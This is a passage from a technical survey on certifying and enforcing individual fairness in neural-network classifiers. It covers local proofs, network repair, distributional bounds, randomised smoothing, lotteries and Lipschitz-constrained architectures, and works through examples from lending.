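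Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low rates on Law School to the small weight they gave fairness during training. When only race and gender could change, the certified rate rose from 25.6% to 51.1%. Zhang and Sun report the same two figures in their swap-test results for Law School, but as empirical fairness rates. An exact match between two different measures would be surprising, so these entries may be certified rates. If so, they show only that the other 48.9% of people lacked a proof, not that their predictions depended on gender.

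The proofs also work for somewhat larger encoders. With 200 hidden units, 200 coordinates and a rule that allowed only numerical features to vary, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people in the Census test set, at an average of 31.9 seconds each. A faster approximation certified 91.4%, at 1.13 seconds each.

The consumer has to trust the producer, which is a weakness of the division of labour. If the producer reports an ε that is too small, the consumer can complete a valid proof for a box that is too small. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if the producer is adversarial.

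### Repairing a network for a hundred people

PROF, a repair method by Ma and colleagues, starts with a trained network and 100 people from its training data. It changes the network until it can prove fairness over each person's similarity set.

PROF first uses bound propagation to compute the range of each value that enters the last layer, separately for each person's similarity set. Gradient descent then adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, while a small sample of training data helps to preserve accuracy. If the ranges shrank to single points, the last layer would receive the same input for everyone in a similarity set. In practice they don't shrink that far, so PROF then uses a MILP to search for the smallest change to the last layer's weights that puts each person's similarity set entirely on one side of the decision threshold.

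Tighter bounds let the repair change the last layer less. In the earlier network with two ReLU units, y = 1 − 0.1·h₁ − 0.1·h₂, and the bank approves a loan if y is at least 0. Separate ranges allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 14 at once, so the repair would have to move both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep y from falling below 0. Symbolic bounds show that h₁ + h₂ is at most 19.6, so weights of −0.051 are enough. The true maximum of the sum is 16, so −0.0625 would be enough. PROF uses symbolic bounds, which led to smaller changes and higher accuracy than separate ranges in the experiments.

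The MILP needs only one yes/no variable for each person in the repair set, to choose which side of the threshold their score falls on, so the number of these variables doesn't grow with the network. A repair took 18 seconds on average. A solution always exists, because the solver could set all the final weights to zero and give everyone the same answer. Minimizing the change to the weights makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

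PROF's proof covers the similarity sets of the 100 chosen people, and it succeeded in all 22 settings. The improvement for other people was measured rather than proved. In the nine settings with one protected attribute, the average share of dataset records with a violation fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, a relative reduction of 95.93%. Among 100,000 random inputs, the share fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, a relative reduction of 93.16%. GRFT, the best of the three other methods, reduced these shares by 71.44% and 72.67%.

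To check attribute swaps, Ma and colleagues tried every value of the protected attribute on each dataset record. A record that passed therefore has a local guarantee, whether or not it was in the repair set. They could only sample from similarity sets that were infinite.

Averages also hide some weak results. With race as the protected attribute, 1.48% of Census records, or about 720 people, still had violations after PROF's repair, compared with 0.64% after GRFT's. On German Credit, PROF removed every measured violation, but accuracy fell to 69.67%, about what a classifier would get by giving everyone the same answer. The Compas result for gender is more convincing, because PROF left no measured violations and accuracy fell from 73.85% to 72.06%.

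### Bounding the average over a population

The distributional guarantee of Wicker and colleagues limits the average gap between a person's score and the scores of similar people. It holds for the observed population and for every population within a Wasserstein distance γ of it. In its simplest form, this distance is the average difference between old and new descriptions when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. If γ is 0.1 and there are 1,000 applicants, all 1,000 descriptions could change by 0.1, or 100 of them could change by 1 while the others stay the same.

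The calculation starts with a bound for each person. The similarity metric may treat some combinations of features as more relevant than others, so the set of similar people is an ellipsoid. As a convex approximation, Wicker and colleagues enclose it in a box that extends δ√S_jj from the person in each feature j, where δ is the similarity threshold and S is the matrix that defines the metric. Bound propagation through the network then gives a range of scores for the whole box, and the width of this range is an upper bound on the person's gap. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions.

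The box fits the set of similar people less closely as the number of features grows. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its box. Most of the box can therefore represent people who aren't similar, and including them may give a fair network a loose bound.

To cover nearby populations, the method enlarges each person's box by an extra radius, with the average extra radius limited to γ. The guarantee is the largest average bound that any division of the extra radius can produce. For example, with two people and γ = 0.1, the extra radii can total 0.2. Giving all of it to Anna raises her bound from 0.01 to 0.02, while giving it all to Ben raises his from 0.05 to 0.60, because his enlarged box reaches a region where scores change quickly. The worst case is giving it all to Ben, which makes the average bound 0.305. A search that stopped at an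 equal split could report a much lower figure, which wouldn't be a valid guarantee.

The method's search can stop at a local peak and miss the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that it finds the maximum because each person's bound can only rise as the radius grows, but rising functions can still produce several local peaks when they share a budget. In 6 of 15 comparisons, the search's result was lower than that of a separate numerical optimisation, by up to 0.033 where typical values were around 0.3. Wicker and colleagues consider errors of this size acceptable, which is reasonable for an estimate, but a sound certificate must never be too low. A standard dual bound would avoid the problem because it remains valid even if the search for the best one stops early.

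The main experiments used networks with two layers of 256 units and based similarity on gender and the features that correlate with it. The table shows the results for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, with γ = 0.1 and 1,000 test cases. A bound of 1 is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Bound on average gap, observed people | Bound on average gap, nearby populations |
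|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without gender | 82.0% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| On sampled similar people | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Against each person's bound | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| Against the distributional bound | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

The classifier with the strongest guarantee is 9.5 percentage points less accurate than one that leaves out gender. Its guarantee also looks stronger partly because the 1,000 test cases are treated as the whole population. By the paper's formula for sampling error, a sample of 1,000 people estimates the average to within about 0.043 with 95% confidence. For the population behind the sample, the guarantee of 0.042 therefore becomes about 0.085.

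The main advantage of these bounds is that they can be used to train larger networks, though they get looser as the networks grow. Wicker and colleagues used them to train networks with up to 4,096 hidden units in less than an hour on a laptop, whereas the MILP-based training of Benussi and colleagues took up to ten hours for 64 units on a machine with several graphics processors.

Wicker and colleagues also tested the guarantee on real changes in population. They trained networks on census data from California and applied them to other states. They set γ to the upper quartile of the distances between the states' populations. The certified bounds were above the average gaps they computed for the other states, and reasonably close to those gaps for networks trained with the distributional bound. Differences between years from 2015 to 2021 were smaller than those between states. A quarter of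 the pairs of states were further apart than γ, so the certificate doesn't cover changes between them. A bank also has to choose γ before it knows how its future applicants will differ.

### What an unlucky person can infer

If the average gap is at most 0.042, up to 4.2% of people can have a gap of 1, the largest possible. An applicant can't tell from the certificate whether she is one of them, but she can infer that large gaps are fairly rare, because at most 8.4% of people can have a gap of 0.5 or more.

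The same arithmetic applies to groups. If self-employed women make up 10% of the population, their average gap can be at most 0.42. For a group that makes up less than 4.2%, the certificate doesn't limit the average gap, since all of its members could have the maximum gap. A regulator could ask for a separate certificate for each group that matters, but would have to name the groups in advance.

The unlucky applicant should ask for her own bound, which the bank has to compute anyway to get the average. If it is small, she has a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone else. If it is large, either similar people get very different scores or the box used to compute the bound was too loose. Searching for a similar person with a very different score might show which explanation is right.

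### Does a test-set certificate help the next applicant?

LCIFR's certified rate of 97.3% on Health means the proof succeeded for about 42,500 people in the test set. If the next patient comes from the same population, the proof will probably succeed for her too. With so many test cases, the margin of error is only about 0.15 percentage points. German Credit has only 200 test cases, so its 95.5% could easily be 92% or 98% in the wider population. Both rates describe how often the proof works and don't prove anything about a particular new person.

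A certificate issued for one person can sometimes cover another. If only gender may change, everyone with the same permitted features has the same similarity set, so a past applicant's certificate also covers a new applicant whose file is otherwise identical. This doesn't work with numerical tolerances. Suppose a certificate guarantees the same decision for a 40-year-old and everyone up to four years older or younger. A new applicant aged 43 gets that decision too, but she is also similar to people aged 45 to 47, whom the certificate doesn't cover. She does have a guarantee for a tolerance of one year, because everyone aged 42 to 44 is in the original range.

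Few new applicants will benefit from this, since they would have to be close to a certified person in every numerical feature and match that person in most categorical ones. *FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) similarly criticizes LCIFR, arguing that even near-zero unfairness on a test set doesn't guarantee fairness for other inputs. This is true of the test results, but LCIFR can also compute a new certificate for each new person.

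### Computing a certificate for each applicant

A local proof needs only the model, the similarity rule and the applicant's data, so a bank can run one before announcing a decision. For small tabular models, these proofs are fast enough to make this practical. LCIFR's proofs averaged from 0.02 seconds per case on Law School to 1.23 seconds on Crime. The box method of Wicker and colleagues is faster still, and they suggest using it for real-time decision support.

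The bank needs a plan for applicants whose proof fails. It could send them to a human reviewer, but at LCIFR's 75.6% certification rate on Compas, that would be about a quarter of applicants. Referrals can also treat similar people differently, because near the edge of the certified region one applicant gets an automatic answer while a similar one waits for review. The certificate guarantees that the classifier would have given both the same answer, but it doesn't constrain the reviewer.

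Mohammadi and colleagues avoid failed proofs by changing the decision. Their tool, FETA, keeps an applicant's permitted features fixed and returns the network's majority decision across all combinations of protected attributes. Applicants who differ only in protected attributes therefore get the same answer, so attribute-swap fairness holds for every possible applicant, and the bank doesn't have to retrain the network.

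If gender is the only protected attribute and has two recorded values, every case in which the network's decision depends on gender is a tie. The paper's definition gives both people the positive decision in a tie, but its printed algorithm reverses the network's decision whenever at least half of the combinations disagree with it. If the network approves a woman and refuses her male counterpart, the algorithm therefore refuses the woman and approves the man. The proof applies to the definition but not to the printed algorithm, which should return the positive decision in a tie.

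FETA uses a MILP solver to search for disagreeing combinations. This took less than half a second per applicant on German Credit and Law School, but about two minutes on a version of the Census data with five protected attributes. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 81.57% to 73.23%. Retraining the network on counterexamples beforehand reduced the time to about 10 seconds and raised accuracy to 79.46%.

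The final decision depends only on permitted features, so a network that never sees the protected attributes has the same guarantee. Mohammadi and colleagues report that FETA with retraining is more accurate than such a network on Law School (84.14% compared with 74.19%). But they trained the comparison network on the same 2% of the data, and for the same number of rounds, that they used to fine-tune an already trained network, so the result doesn't show that voting is better than leaving the attributes out. Voting is more useful to a bank that has bought a finished model and can't retrain it.

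A bank whose model is too large to verify can still check the decisions the model makes. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that stores every past decision and compares each new applicant with earlier ones. If a similar person got a different decision, the monitor raises an alarm and lists the conflicting cases for human experts. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model's size doesn't matter. The tool took at most a few seconds per decision on image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters.

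If the monitor has never raised an alarm, no two similar people have received different decisions so far. This is weaker than a local certificate, which also covers similar people who never applied. If a bank refuses a woman a loan and no similar man has applied, the monitor has nothing to compare her with. If such a man applies a year later and is approved, the monitor raises an alarm in time for the bank to review his case, but by then the woman has gone a year without a loan.

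## How far does randomised smoothing carry over from robustness to fairness?

Randomised smoothing uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so, like a monitor, it works with models of any size. It also changes the model, which allows a proof that a monitor lacks. The smoothed model runs the original on many noisy copies of each input and combines the answers. Two similar people have nearly the same noisy copies, so their results can't differ by much, whatever the original model does.

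### Smoothing for robustness

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of an input x. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often to the noisy copies. If there are two labels and the more common one has probability p, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance

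R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, called L².

The proof works out the worst case. Suppose f approves a share p of one applicant's noisy copies, and a second applicant is at distance r from the first. Of all classifiers with this p, the one that approves the fewest of the second applicant's copies has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the line between the two applicants. It approves a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of them, which is above one half exactly when r is less than R. The proof holds for any f, including a very large network.

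The guarantee is local, and its radius differs from person to person. With σ = 1, the radius is about 1 for an applicant with p = 0.84, about 0.25 for one with p = 0.60, and about 0.03 for one with p = 0.51. It falls to zero at the decision boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence limit, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One of their classifiers was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of the test images. No other certification method could handle networks of that size at the time.

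### One bound for every pair

Metric fairness has to hold for every pair of people, including those near the decision boundary. Yeom and Fredrikson get this guarantee by using the smoothed probabilities instead of the most common label. For any weighted Lᵖ metric D, they draw a noise vector t with density proportional to exp(−2D(0, t)). The smoothed probabilities are then metric-fair under D for any base model.

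The proof compares an applicant x with an applicant x + v. Adding noise to x + v is the same as adding shifted noise to x. By the triangle inequality, D(0, t − v) is at least D(0, t) − D(0, v), so the shifted density is nowhere more than

c = exp(2D(0, v))

times the original density, and the same argument in reverse shows that it is nowhere less than 1/c times the original. The probability of a label is the total density over all the points where f gives that label, so it also changes by at most a factor of c.

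Let p and q be the two approval probabilities, with q the larger. Then q ≤ c·p, and the same limit for refusals gives 1 − p ≤ c·(1 − q). The gap is largest when p = 1/(c + 1) and q = c/(c + 1), so

q − p ≤ (c − 1)/(c + 1) ≤ (ln c)/2 = D(0, v).

At a distance of 0.1, c is about 1.22 and the gap is at most 0.0997, so the last step loosens the bound very little.

The limit on the gap comes from research on differential privacy. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. In the smoothed model, the factor depends instead on the distance between two people, so someone who sees only the model's answer can hardly tell similar people apart.

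Ordinary differential privacy would not be enough, because it treats a tiny change in a score the same as a large one. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) point out in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that a private rule's probabilities can therefore still jump at a threshold. Metric differential privacy, as they call it, rules out such jumps by tying the factor by which probabilities may change to the distance between scores. Smoothing for robustness also began with privacy arguments, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still introduces it that way.

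### How much noise fairness needs

For classifiers with two labels, Yeom and Fredrikson prove a Gaussian version for weighted L² metrics, where

D(x, x′) = √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + w_d(x_d − x_d′)²).

The noise in feature i needs a variance of 1/(2πwᵢ). The worst case is again a flat decision boundary. Moving a Gaussian with standard deviation σ by one unit shifts at most 1/(σ√(2π)) of its probability across such a boundary, which is the height of its density at the peak. Setting this bound equal to √wᵢ and solving for σ² gives the variance.

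Suppose a bank measures income in standard deviations, and a difference of one unit may change the chance of approval by at most 0.1. Then √w = 0.1, so w = 0.01, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4 units, which is large because most applicants are within two units of the average. The table shows the effect on a base classifier that approves everyone with above-average income.

| Largest change per unit | Weight w | Standard deviation of noise | Chance at 2 units below average | Chance at 2 units above average |
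|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 40 | 48% | 52% |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 50% | 50% |

The gap between 31% and 69% is small mostly because the requirement limits it. A limit of 0.1 per unit allows at most 40 percentage points over four units, and smoothing achieves 38.

A weight of zero means that a feature must make no difference, and the formula then requires infinite noise, which would completely hide the feature's value. Nobody can draw infinite noise, so the bank deletes the feature instead. Smoothing therefore has no advantage over leaving gender out for attribute-swap fairness, but it is more useful for features that should matter a little.

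Yeom and Fredrikson stress that their bound doesn't follow from Cohen and colleagues' radius, because the radius varies between inputs. The Gaussian version does follow from a more general result that Cohen and colleagues mention in a footnote: Φ⁻¹(h(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, where h(x) is the smoothed probability and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This result also gives a tighter bound for applicants far from the decision boundary. With σ = 4, if one applicant has a 2% chance, another applicant one unit away can have at most a 3.6% chance, whereas the metric-fairness bound allows 12%.

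### The experiment on four datasets

Yeom and Fredrikson smoothed networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. The networks predicted high incomes from Census data, reoffending from Compas data, the score Chicago's police used to rate people's risk of involvement in shootings, and epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity. They trained the networks on noisy data because a network trained only on clean data may classify noisy inputs badly.

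On the first three datasets, the unsmoothed network's accuracy was within 1.5% of a logistic regression's, so there was little reason to use a network. On Seizure, the network reached 96.6% and the logistic regression 82.2%. The Gaussian-smoothed network stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the unsmoothed one for L¹ and L² metrics.

Laplace smoothing, the version with density exp(−2D(0, t)), did worse than Gaussian smoothing. Yeom and Fredrikson attribute this to its heavier tails, which produce more copies that look nothing like the original input. The difference is large when there are many features. For an L² metric on Seizure's 178 readings, Laplace noise moves an input by an average distance of 89, while Gaussian noise with the same fairness guarantee moves it by about 5.

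The metric makes the Seizure result less impressive. Its weights were those of the logistic regression, scaled to average 1. For a feature with weight 1, the guarantee allows a one-unit difference to change the probability by 1, which is no restriction. Two recordings that differ by only 0.1 units in every reading are at an L² distance of about 1.3, so the guarantee doesn't limit the difference between their probabilities either. Logistic regression weights also reflect what predicts the outcome in the data, which may not be what a regulator considers relevant.

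The L¹ guarantee has a separate problem when weights are below 1. The paper reuses the L¹ weights for the Gaussian noise because it takes the L² distance to be never larger than the L¹ distance, which can fail for such weights. With a weight of 0.25 and a difference of 0.1, the L¹ distance is 0.025 but the L² distance is 0.05, so the noise permits twice the intended gap. Squaring the weights first would fix this but would also double the noise in that feature. If the experiments followed the printed rule, the L¹ accuracies may be too high.

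### What sampling adds to the error

The theorems describe exact probabilities, but a bank has to estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. Yeom and Fredrikson allow an extra gap of 0.01 and show that with two labels and n samples per person, the chance of exceeding it is at most

4 · exp(−n · 0.01²).

For n = 100,000, this is 4e⁻¹⁰, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The bound applies to each pair of people separately, because the proof begins by fixing two people, although the definition could be read as covering all pairs at once. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, and the bound would allow about 9,000 of them, on average, to exceed the limit.

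A guarantee for all pairs at once does not need many more samples. If every applicant's estimate is within 0.005 of the true probability, the errors for any pair add up to at most the extra 0.01. By the same kind of inequality, about 370,000 samples per person are enough to achieve this for all 10,000 applicants together, with the same failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

The number of samples grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible applicants. If the bank draws the noise once, stores it and uses it for everyone, 740,000 samples are enough for a trillion possible applicants. Smoothing can therefore give a global certificate with a stated error probability when records are rounded to a limited number of possible values. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the network. Storing the noise also ensures that identical applications get the same score.

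This argument fails if features can take infinitely many values. A guarantee that covers all of them at once would need some assumption about the network, which the original theorem does not require.

### From probabilities to decisions

A bank that approves everyone whose smoothed probability is above 50% is using a fixed threshold again, so it loses metric fairness. Yeom and Fredrikson acknowledge this. The accuracies in their experiment come from choosing the most likely label, so their theorem doesn't cover the classifiers being measured. They also report the average probability that the smoothed model gives to the correct label, which is the expected accuracy if the bank draws each decision at random using those probabilities. For example, an applicant who should be approved and has a 69% chance of approval counts as fully correct under the threshold but only 69% correct under random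 draws.

Some protection remains after thresholding, because Cohen and colleagues' local guarantee still applies. If an applicant's smoothed probability is 60%, everyone within a distance of about 0.1 under D gets the same decision. Peychev and colleagues rely on such local guarantees for their photographs. Applicants close to 50% have almost no protection, so a bank that wants metric fairness for everybody has to report scores or hold lotteries. If it reports scores, whoever uses them to make decisions faces the same problem.

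Drawing one random threshold for all applicants preserves metric fairness on average, but it leaves the number of approvals to chance. If 1,000 applicants all have approval probabilities close to 50%, the bank will approve nearly all of them or nearly none.

Wu and colleagues reduce this variation by sorting people into random buckets and drawing a separate threshold for each bucket. The chance that two people land in different buckets equals their distance, so similar people usually share a threshold. This weakens the fairness guarantee somewhat. If the probabilities satisfy metric fairness with constant 1, two people at a distance of 0.05 can get different decisions 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, plus a small rounding error. In one of the paper's examples, there is at least a 75% chance that the classifier drawn treats both people alike in at least 76% of all pairs within that distance.

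For a fixed number of places, Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery in which the chance of selection rises linearly with the score, from 0 for weak candidates to 1 for strong ones. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, and the two middle candidates' scores differ by 0.3. The slope is 2, so two candidates' chances differ by at most twice the difference in their scores. If the scores come from a smoothed model, the chances therefore differ by at most 2D.

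Many research funders already hold lotteries, but they usually sort candidates into three tiers, which are accepted automatically, given an equal chance, or rejected automatically. The chance of selection therefore still jumps between tiers. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's probability of selection by more than 0.3 under existing designs.

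### Would people accept a lottery?

The main moral argument for lotteries concerns scarce goods. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, for example because they need or deserve it. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have survival probabilities of 51% and 49%. Always giving it to the first patient leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although their claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of the claims gives both a chance.

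Jain and colleagues also argue that scores are uncertain estimates and that a fixed rule makes the same mistakes every time. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of hiring software, so an applicant whom the software underrates may be rejected by all of them. This would be less likely if each company used a lottery.

Randomising some decisions can reduce accuracy only slightly. Using Swiss unemployment data, Jain and colleagues simulated giving half the places on support programmes to the highest-scoring people and allocating the other half by lottery among people near the cutoff. The share of places that went to people who would otherwise have been unemployed for at least a year fell by 0.8%.

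Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would only lose a finger without it instead of someone who would die, which would be very unfair. Jain and colleagues apply the objection to two kidney patients with survival chances of 99% and 1%, and respond by limiting lotteries to the middle of the range. Gaussian smoothing alone doesn't limit lotteries this way, since practically everyone keeps some chance of either result, but combining it with Goldberg and colleagues' lottery does.

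They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant on the evidence and not in comparison with others. That rules out random decisions about defendants in the Compas data, and the same objection seems to apply to Chicago's police scores. Bank loans are less clear-cut. A bank can often lend to everyone who is likely to repay, so scarcity is a weaker reason for a lottery, though a fixed cutoff still treats nearly identical applicants in opposite ways.

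People who might be subject to such decisions seem to dislike lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 358 people in the United States about what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. In repeated choices between two options, participants picked a human expert 79.5% of the times it was offered and a random choice 27.9% of the times it was offered. Random choice was more popular for rewards than for punishments.

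The survey doesn't directly test smoothed lotteries, because participants considered hypothetical cases and the random option didn't give stronger candidates better chances. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may accept ordinary lotteries but expect a learning system to be able to find the best answer. Explaining how uncertain the scores are might change some minds, but it probably wouldn't satisfy an applicant who wants a reason for a refusal, because the true reason would be partly bad luck.

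An applicant also needs to know that the draw was honest. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) reports that New York City doesn't tell parents or students how its school admissions system assigns lottery numbers. Officials cite trade secrecy and the risk that parents would game the system. A bank could prevent such gaming by drawing its random number in public after applications close, when it's too late to adjust them.

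### Newer smoothing methods

Recent research on smoothing is mostly about robustness, but some of it would also help with fairness. Sampling is slow for large models, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of it with calculations on the model's output probabilities. This reduces the computation per input by nearly a factor of ten and removes the need to train on noisy data. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives larger certified radii by accounting for how quickly the model's output changes near each input. Both improve local certificates, which could let a bank that uses a threshold certify more applicants.

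*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the amount of noise between inputs. This is harder to do for metric fairness, because Yeom and Fredrikson's proof compares the same noise distribution at two points and doesn't apply if two similar people receive different amounts of noise. The noise can still vary between features. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) varies it between pixels to strengthen the defence, while in the fairness version the weights in the metric determine the amounts.

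Smoothing can also create unfairness. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that accuracy became more unequal between classes as the noise increased. To see how this can happen, suppose the base classifier correctly approves a group of applicants whose values of some feature lie in a band one unit wide, and refuses everyone outside it. With noise of 4 units, only about 10% of the noisy copies of an applicant at the centre of the band fall inside it, and the share is even lower for the rest of the group. Most copies of every member are therefore refused, so the smoothed classifier refuses the whole group.

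Metric fairness doesn't prevent this, because it limits differences in how similar people are treated, not errors. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) gives what it describes as the first bound on a smoothed classifier's error for its worst class, and a training method that reduces this error. The classes are the labels to be predicted, so a bank worried about one group of applicants would have to check that group's error rate separately.

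## Can a classifier be built or trained to be fair by construction?

Randomised smoothing adds noise to a finished model. A bank that trains its own network can get a similar guarantee without noise or sampling by limiting how much the network's output can change when its inputs change.

### Layers that never stretch distances

A function is 1-Lipschitz if it never moves two points further apart than they were. A layer of a ReLU network turns its input z into ReLU(Wz + b), where W is the matrix of weights and b the vector of constants. The largest factor by which W can stretch a vector is its spectral norm. Suppose this norm is at most 1 in every layer, and the fair metric has the form D(x, x′) = ‖A(x − x′)‖, where A is a matrix and ‖·‖ is straight-line length. The bank multiplies each applicant's features by A and feeds the result to the network g, so the score is h(x) = g(Ax). Metric fairness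 then follows in three lines:

‖ReLU(Wz + b) − ReLU(Wz′ + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(z − z′)‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ for each layer,

so |g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ ‖z − z′‖ for the whole network,

so |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖Ax − Ax′‖ = D(x, x′) for every possible pair.

The first step works because setting negative numbers to zero never increases the difference between two numbers. For a weighted L² metric, A rescales each feature. If one unit of income may change the score by at most 0.1, the bank multiplies income by 0.1. A weight of zero deletes the feature, so leaving out gender is a special case of this rescaling.

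This certificate is global and has no error probability. An auditor only has to compute one norm per layer, which is quick even for large networks.

The usual way to keep the norms down comes from research on image generators. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm throughout training, which guarantees a limit. The paper distinguishes this from adding a penalty for large norms to the loss, which only makes them less likely. Fast implementations approximate the norm from below, so a certificate needs accurate norms for the final weights.

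*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) proves that a classifier's Lipschitz constant bounds its individual unfairness, and controls the constant by clamping every weight to a range from −c to c. Clamping is crude because it rules out layers whose norms are small enough. A layer with 20 inputs and 20 outputs is guaranteed to have a norm of at most 1 only if c is at most 0.05. That limit excludes a layer that just copies its inputs, which has weights of 1, even though its norm is also 1.

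Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, use spectral normalisation in a system that matches buy and sell orders on financial markets. With several group-fairness constraints added, the system kept 95.9% of the throughput of an unconstrained one. The guarantee measures similarity by the straight-line distance between market states, which consist of prices, volumes and recent history. It therefore ensures that similar market conditions lead to similar allocations, but not that the system treats similar traders alike.

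Measuring a classifier's Lipschitz constant on a dataset gives a much weaker guarantee than building the constant into the classifier. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* divides the difference in scores by the distance between the two people for each pair in the data, and calls a model fair if the 99th percentile of these ratios is at most 1. Among 1,000 people, this test allows about 5,000 pairs to exceed the limit.

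According to *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, other methods save computation by imposing the limit only on pairs within some distance τ of each other. If the limit held for all such pairs of possible inputs in a connected box, it would also hold for more distant pairs, because the straight line between any two inputs can be cut into steps shorter than τ, and the limits on the steps add up to the limit on the whole distance. But the limit is usually imposed only on pairs of recorded people, and there may be no recorded people between two distant ones, so the limit may not hold for that pair.

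### What the limit costs

Multiplying the layers' norms can greatly overestimate how steep a network is. In the earlier example with two ReLU units, the first layer's norm is 8.49 and the second's is 0.141, so their product is 1.2, but the network's steepest slope is only 0.61. Shrinking the weights until the product is 1 would reduce the steepest slope to 0.51, about half of what the metric allows.

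ReLU units make this worse because they discard half of the signal. Suppose a score should equal the distance of x from a typical value of zero, so the target is |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz. A network can compute x/√2 and −x/√2, apply ReLU to both, and add the results with weights of 1/√2. Both layers have a norm of 1, but the output is only |x|/2. If the network instead sorts the two numbers and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger, with weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, the output is exactly |x|.

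This sorting step is called GroupSort. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) shows that GroupSort networks whose weight matrices preserve lengths can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also finds that ReLU networks lose expressive power when their weights are limited, but GroupSort networks remain expressive, especially when they sort larger groups. ReLUs are therefore probably a poor choice for a bank that wants a metric-fair network.

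The fairness requirement itself limits accuracy, whatever the architecture. If the most accurate score is 0.1 for one applicant and 0.9 for another at distance 0.2, a fair score must be wrong by at least 0.3 for one of them. *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (2026) studies how to find the fair score with the smallest worst-case deviation from an accurate one. The error after T queries falls only as T^(−1/m), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the dimension. With 12 features, halving the error takes about 4,096 times as many queries. A constrained network is fair from the start, but its score may be far from the best fair one.

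The loss in accuracy nearly disappears if the bank uses the score only to make yes/no decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that the 1-Lipschitz limit clearly restricts networks that predict numbers but doesn't restrict classifiers in the same way. Dividing a score by a large enough constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its sign, so a bank that approves everyone with a score above zero would make the same decisions.

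This is a serious weakness for fairness. When every feature has a positive weight in the metric, any ReLU network can pass as metric-fair after such a division, however much its decisions discriminate. The limit matters only if the bank reports the scores themselves or uses them as probabilities in a lottery.

A thresholded score still gives local certificates. If an applicant's score is 0.3 above the threshold, everyone within distance 0.3 is also above it and gets the same decision. Establishing this takes only one run of the network. Dividing the score by ten, the trick described above, would shrink the certified distance to 0.03. According to *Pay attention to your loss*, the signed distance to the decision boundary is the best score for this purpose, and accuracy and robustness often conflict.

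The same limit on slopes can rule out another kind of unfairness. In the toy hiring network, a woman with three years' experience did better than one with five years' experience and the same interview score. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) prevents such reversals by limiting the network's slope and adding one extra connection. If the network's slope in experience is always between −λ and λ, adding λ times experience to the output makes the slope lie between 0 and 2λ, so more experience can never lower the score. To also keep the score from rising by more than 0.1 per year of experience, the bank sets λ to 0.05.

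The method performed competitively on tasks ranging from social applications to particle physics. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) warns that some Lipschitz architectures are too restrictive for monotonic networks, which often need slopes at the edge of the permitted range. The paper also uses GroupSort.

### Putting the worst case into the training loss

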